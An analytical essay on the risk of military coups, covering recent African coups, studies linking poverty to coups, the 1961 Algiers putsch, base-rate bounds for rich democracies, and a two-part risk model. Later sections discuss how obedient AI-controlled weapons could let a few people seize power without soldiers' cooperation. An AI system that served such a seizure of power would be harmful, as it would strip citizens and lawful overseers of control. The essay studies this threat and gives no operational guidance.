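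Coups in Africa have continued. In October 2025 soldiers in Madagascar removed the president after weeks of youth protests, and in November officers in Guinea-Bissau took over three days after an election. Soldiers in Benin attempted a coup in December but failed. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) notes that all three happened within eight weeks. By allAfrica's count, the coup in Guinea-Bissau was Africa's eleventh successful takeover since 2020. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists only ten because it leaves out Chad, where the army installed the president's son in 2021 after the president died of battle wounds.

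On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought for several hours in the capital against forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had taken power in a coup three years earlier. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls this the most serious challenge he has faced. Asadu's *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that loyal troops defeated the rebels with Russian help. Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their data provisionally and announced that substantial revisions would follow, so all these totals may change somewhat.

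None of this happened in a rich country. Cebotari and colleagues put the average probability of having at least one coup at 28% for the poorest fifth of countries and under 5% for the richest fifth. About 92% of attempts took place in autocracies, a category that includes countries with unfair elections, and 53% of those attempts succeeded. These rounded figures imply roughly 40 attempts in democracies, of which fewer than ten seem to have succeeded. The real number of successes may well be higher, because a successful coup turns a democracy into an autocracy, and classifying countries by their status at the end of the year would count some of these coups as having happened in autocracies.

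The number of coups also depends on the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945. Its totals are this large partly because it includes attempts by outsiders. It also counts the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup, while VOA's table lists no coups in North America.

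### Poverty, growth and earlier coups

The best-known study of coups and income is Londregan and Poole's *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), which used data from 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that poorer countries were much more likely to have coups, and that a coup made further coups more likely. They called this combination the coup trap. They found little evidence that coups slowed income growth, so the link between poverty and coups is less likely to exist only because coups make countries poorer.

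An article in The Globalist cites "one classic study", apparently by the article's own writers, which found that each doubling of income per person cuts the probability of a successful military coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. If this held at all income levels, a country with $48,000 per person would be five doublings above one with $1,500, and its risk would be between 13 and about 400 times lower. This range is so wide that the result is a poor basis for calculating the risk in a country as rich as the United States.

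Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and a study of one cause can give a misleading result if it controls for the wrong set of others. To address this, *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes in more than three million regressions, combining each cause with many different sets of others. The data were monthly and covered 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. For most of the causes, the estimated effect did not hold up across these combinations. The paper found that slow economic growth, earlier coups and other kinds of political violence were especially conducive to coups. The test is so strict that a cause could fail it and still matter.

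Cebotari and colleagues tried to predict coups from many factors acting together. They examined what changed in the ten years around each coup, then trained machine-learning models on more than 50 years of data from more than 190 countries. Weak growth, inflation and insecurity were among the danger signs that rose shortly before coups. Young populations, poverty, inequality and weak government made countries more vulnerable. The model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020–23, which were not in its training data. They caution that a good predictor need not be a cause, and they did not try to predict a coup's immediate trigger. In Niger in 2023, the trigger was reportedly the president's plan to dismiss the head of his guard. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP 2026) makes a similar distinction between deep causes and triggers in its analysis of the three African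 events of late 2025.

They found that economic and political shocks hardly changed the predicted risk of a coup in countries with strong economies and institutions. A recession that might lead to a coup in a fragile state would mostly make a Danish government lose votes.

Taeko Hiroi and Sawa Omori found that coups cluster in regimes that mix democracy with autocracy. Brosio (2025) cites their work in *The Coup Trap* to support the point that competitive elections affect how likely a coup is. A country can therefore lose some of its protection against coups without becoming poorer, if its leaders weaken elections and courts until it resembles these mixed regimes.

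### Algiers, 1961

The clearest coup attempt against a rich democracy took place in French Algeria in 1961. France was then among the world's richer countries, although its income per person was closer to that of a middle-income country today. President Charles de Gaulle was preparing to let Algeria become independent, and French voters had backed him in a referendum in January. On the night of 21 April, paratroopers of the Foreign Legion occupied the main buildings in Algiers on behalf of four retired generals. Their leader, Maurice Challe, had commanded all French forces in Algeria until a year earlier. The paratroopers arrested both the government's representative and the current commander-in-chief.

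Some commanders elsewhere in Algeria joined, some refused and many waited. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade every soldier to obey the generals. Most of the French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts, and they heard him on their transistor radios. Many then ignored or obstructed officers who sided with Challe. Aircrews flew transport planes to France, so the generals had no way to land paratroopers near Paris. Millions of French workers stopped work for an hour in protest. Challe gave himself up on 26 April.

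Wealth and democracy had not prevented the attempt. Challe had some of the best regiments in the army and thought he could win over the rest. He failed because so many people below him refused to follow. De Gaulle's broadcast let each of them know that the others had heard the same order, as the king's did in Spain twenty years later. Transistor radios, which were fairly new, helped the lawful government by letting de Gaulle speak to conscripts without going through their officers.

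With automated regiments and aircraft, Challe would not have had to worry about conscripts with radios. But he held no official post, and the paratroopers who followed him did so largely because of his reputation and their anger about Algeria. Machines that checked his authority would have rejected his orders. De Gaulle, or anyone in Paris who could cancel the commanders' access, might have stopped the machines within minutes. An automated army would probably have been harder for Challe to misuse than the army of 1961 was, but it would have been more open to misuse by the serving commander-in-chief, whom Challe had to lock up, and by de Gaulle himself.

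The same army had succeeded three years earlier. In May 1958 officers in Algiers defied the government and paratroopers took control of Corsica. Under the threat of a landing near Paris, parliament voted de Gaulle into office. The vote was legal, so whether France had a coup in 1958 depends on how "coup" is defined. Including this case makes a large difference to the number of coups in rich democracies, which is otherwise close to zero.

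### What an empty record can show

If a group of countries has never had a successful coup, its risk could be zero or merely low. Researchers measure such experience in country-years, meaning one country observed for one year. If the true risk is *r* per country-year, the chance of seeing no success in *N* country-years is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*r* ≈ 3/*N*

A risk above 3/*N* would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians usually treat 3/*N* as the highest risk compatible with the record.

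An actual count can start with the twenty countries that founded the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, in 1961. Sixteen were democracies and richer than the other four (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey). Those sixteen had no successful coup in the 1,040 country-years from 1961 to 2025, so the upper limit on the rate is about 0.29% a year. Adding Japan, Finland, Australia and New Zealand from the years they joined brings the total to 1,267 country-years and lowers the limit to 0.24%.

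The result depends on which countries are included. Greece was a democracy in 1961, though poorer than any of the sixteen, and army officers overthrew its government in 1967. Adding its democratic years gives one successful coup in about 1,100 country-years and raises the limit to 0.43%. Portugal and Turkey also had successful coups after 1961, and Spain had a failed one. Even among these allies, then, all the successful coups were in the poorest countries.

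The political scientist Adam Przeworski reached a similar count by a different method. In 2005 he reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, though 35 democracies had spent a combined total of about 1,000 years above that income. About 70 poorer democracies had collapsed. His count covers every way a democracy can end, so it puts an upper limit of about 0.3% a year on their combined risk. Thailand had a coup a year later at roughly Argentina's 1975 income, and Hungary's democracy decayed at a higher income.

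The Algiers putsch is the only clear attempt to overthrow the government in any of the sixteen countries, a rate of about 0.1% per country per year. Powell and Thyne's dataset has 491 attempts in somewhat more than 12,000 country-years, a rate of about 4%. The rate in rich democracies is perhaps a fortieth of that, although counting a second event, such as the attack on the US Capitol, would double it.

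If sixteen countries each had an annual risk of 0.29%, the upper limit, there would be about a 90% chance of at least one successful coup among them within fifty years. The limit is also too low because it assumes that the country-years are independent, and most of the sixteen countries belonged to the same alliance, relied on American protection and faced the same enemy. If their 1,040 country-years contain only as much information as 300 independent ones, the limit rises to 1%.

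### Which protections depend on soldiers

The reassuring interpretation of this record is that something about rich democracies defeats or discourages plotters whatever the technology. Since 1961, the armies of these sixteen countries have adopted computers, satellites and drones, and several have held nuclear weapons. Television and then the internet changed how their citizens learn about politics. None of their governments fell to a coup. AI might strengthen this protection by making countries richer. If doubling income cuts the risk by 40% to 70% in rich countries too, AI that doubled incomes would reduce a risk of 0.1% to between 0.03% and 0.06%.

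Those technologies all needed people to operate them, which weakens the comparison. A tank needs a crew, who can abandon it, and a drone of the kind armies used in the 2010s needed a pilot, a mechanic and someone to load the missile. New weapons changed how soldiers fought without removing the need to persuade them. Davidson and colleagues predict a technology that would remove this need. The historical record contains no such technology, so it can't be used to test their prediction.

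How much of the old protection would survive depends on how it works. Gassebner and colleagues organise the proposed causes with a simple formula for what a plotter can expect from a coup:

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *B* is the value of success to him and *C*, a negative number, is the value of failure. He tries if the total exceeds the value of his present life. If *B* is 100, *C* is −50 and his present life is worth 10, he needs at least a 40% chance of success. If *B* doubles because the country is richer, 24% is enough.

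In a rich democracy, the prize for a successful coup is enormous and the penalty for a failed one is fairly mild. Gassebner and colleagues note that autocracies are more likely than democracies to torture or execute failed plotters. Challe was sentenced to fifteen years and served less than six. Neither *B* nor *C* can therefore explain why so few people try. The reason must be that potential plotters already live well, have scruples, or think they would fail. AI would most directly change the last of these. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, the absence of attempts is weak evidence of what the same people would do with a better chance.

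The main explanations for the safety of rich democracies depend on soldiers to different degrees.

| Protection | How it lowers the risk | If obedient machines replace soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Officers have good careers to lose | Only the plotter's own career still counts |
| No recent coup | Officers expect an attempt to fail | The machines don't consider who will win |
| Respected elections and courts | Soldiers feel bound by them and expect others to | It depends whose orders the machines accept |
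| Growth and little violence | Plotters have no crisis to exploit | Still discourages a plotter who wants public support |
| A complex economy | A new ruler needs millions of skilled workers | Unchanged until machines do that work |
| Foreign partners | They can cut off trade, money or recognition | Unchanged, unless the country is strong enough to ignore them |

The three protections that rely most on soldiers are also the ones that act fastest. Soldiers who disobey can stop a coup while it is happening, whereas a trade embargo or a shortage of engineers hurts a new ruler after he has taken power. The slower protections might still deter him, but only if he thinks that far ahead and believes they will work.

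The coup trap may also work differently with AI weapons. According to Gassebner and colleagues, a recent coup makes another more likely partly because it shows plotters that they can organise one. That lesson applies to a particular army and its officers, which may be why a 2016 study by Michael Miller and colleagues found that coups don't spread from country to country. But several countries may have bought the same automated weapons, and a method of taking them over in one country could work in the others. A coup abroad could then put a rich democracy at risk.

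Political scientists also don't fully understand why coups are rare in wealthy democracies. Gassebner and colleagues begin their paper with Przeworski's admission that he doesn't know why people with guns ever obey people without them. Anyone who shares his doubt can't be confident about whether machines will obey in the same way.

### A risk made of two parts

Someone who has to put a number on the danger can combine both arguments. Let *r*₀ be the yearly risk of a successful coup if the old protections still work, *q* the chance that automation changes how coups succeed, and *r*₁ the yearly risk if it does. The total is

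(1 − *q*)*r*₀ + *q r*₁

If *r*₀ is 0.1% (within the limit from the sixteen countries), *q* is 20% and *r*₁ is 2%, the old kind of risk contributes 0.08% a year and the new kind 0.40%, for a total of 0.48%. More than four fifths of that total comes from the new kind of risk, which is calculated from *q* and *r*₁, and neither can be estimated from past coups.

Better historical research would hardly change this answer, which depends far more on the other two numbers. The total would be 0.40% if the old risk were zero and 0.63% if it were 0.29%.

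| Chance that automation changes the mechanism | New risk of 0.5% a year | New risk of 2% a year | New risk of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| 20% | 0.18% | 0.48% | 1.08% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 1.05% | 2.55% |

A sceptic who relies on base rates would choose the top left corner. He might point out that people have often expected a new technology to transform politics, that a risk of 2% a year is about the world's average rate of successful coups since 1950, and that nothing yet justifies treating Canada like the average country in that record. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is a judgement about *q* and *r*₁, and the number of coups in Canada adds no evidence for it. Someone who thinks the danger is great also has to rely on judgement. He can describe a convincing way for a coup to happen, but that doesn't tell him whether to expect one every 20 years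 or every 2,000.

Published work gives little help in choosing the numbers. In their introduction, Davidson and colleagues call the risk of extreme harm "significant" if nobody acts and believe that countermeasures could make it very low, but they don't give a probability for either case. Estimating *r*₁ would also require assuming how many people would want to seize power.

A *q* of 20% could combine a 50% chance that AI becomes able to replace soldiers within the period with a 40% chance that a state then lets a few people control it. There are forecasts for the first of these. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median dates for AI that surpasses people ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined it. They add that many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five to ten years. A reader who accepts the later dates should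 use a much lower *q* for the next decade than one who accepts the earlier ones. The 40% depends mostly on what governments buy and who commands it, so a law or a contract can change it.

Experience would eventually show which reading is right, but slowly if only one country automated its army. Ten years without a coup there would lower the 20% to only about 17%, because even with a new risk of 2% a year, a decade without a coup is more likely than not. If all sixteen countries automated their armies and had no coups for ten years, the 20% would fall to about 1%, assuming automation has the same effect in each. But if the new risk is 2% a year, we would expect about three successful coups across the sixteen countries in those ten years.
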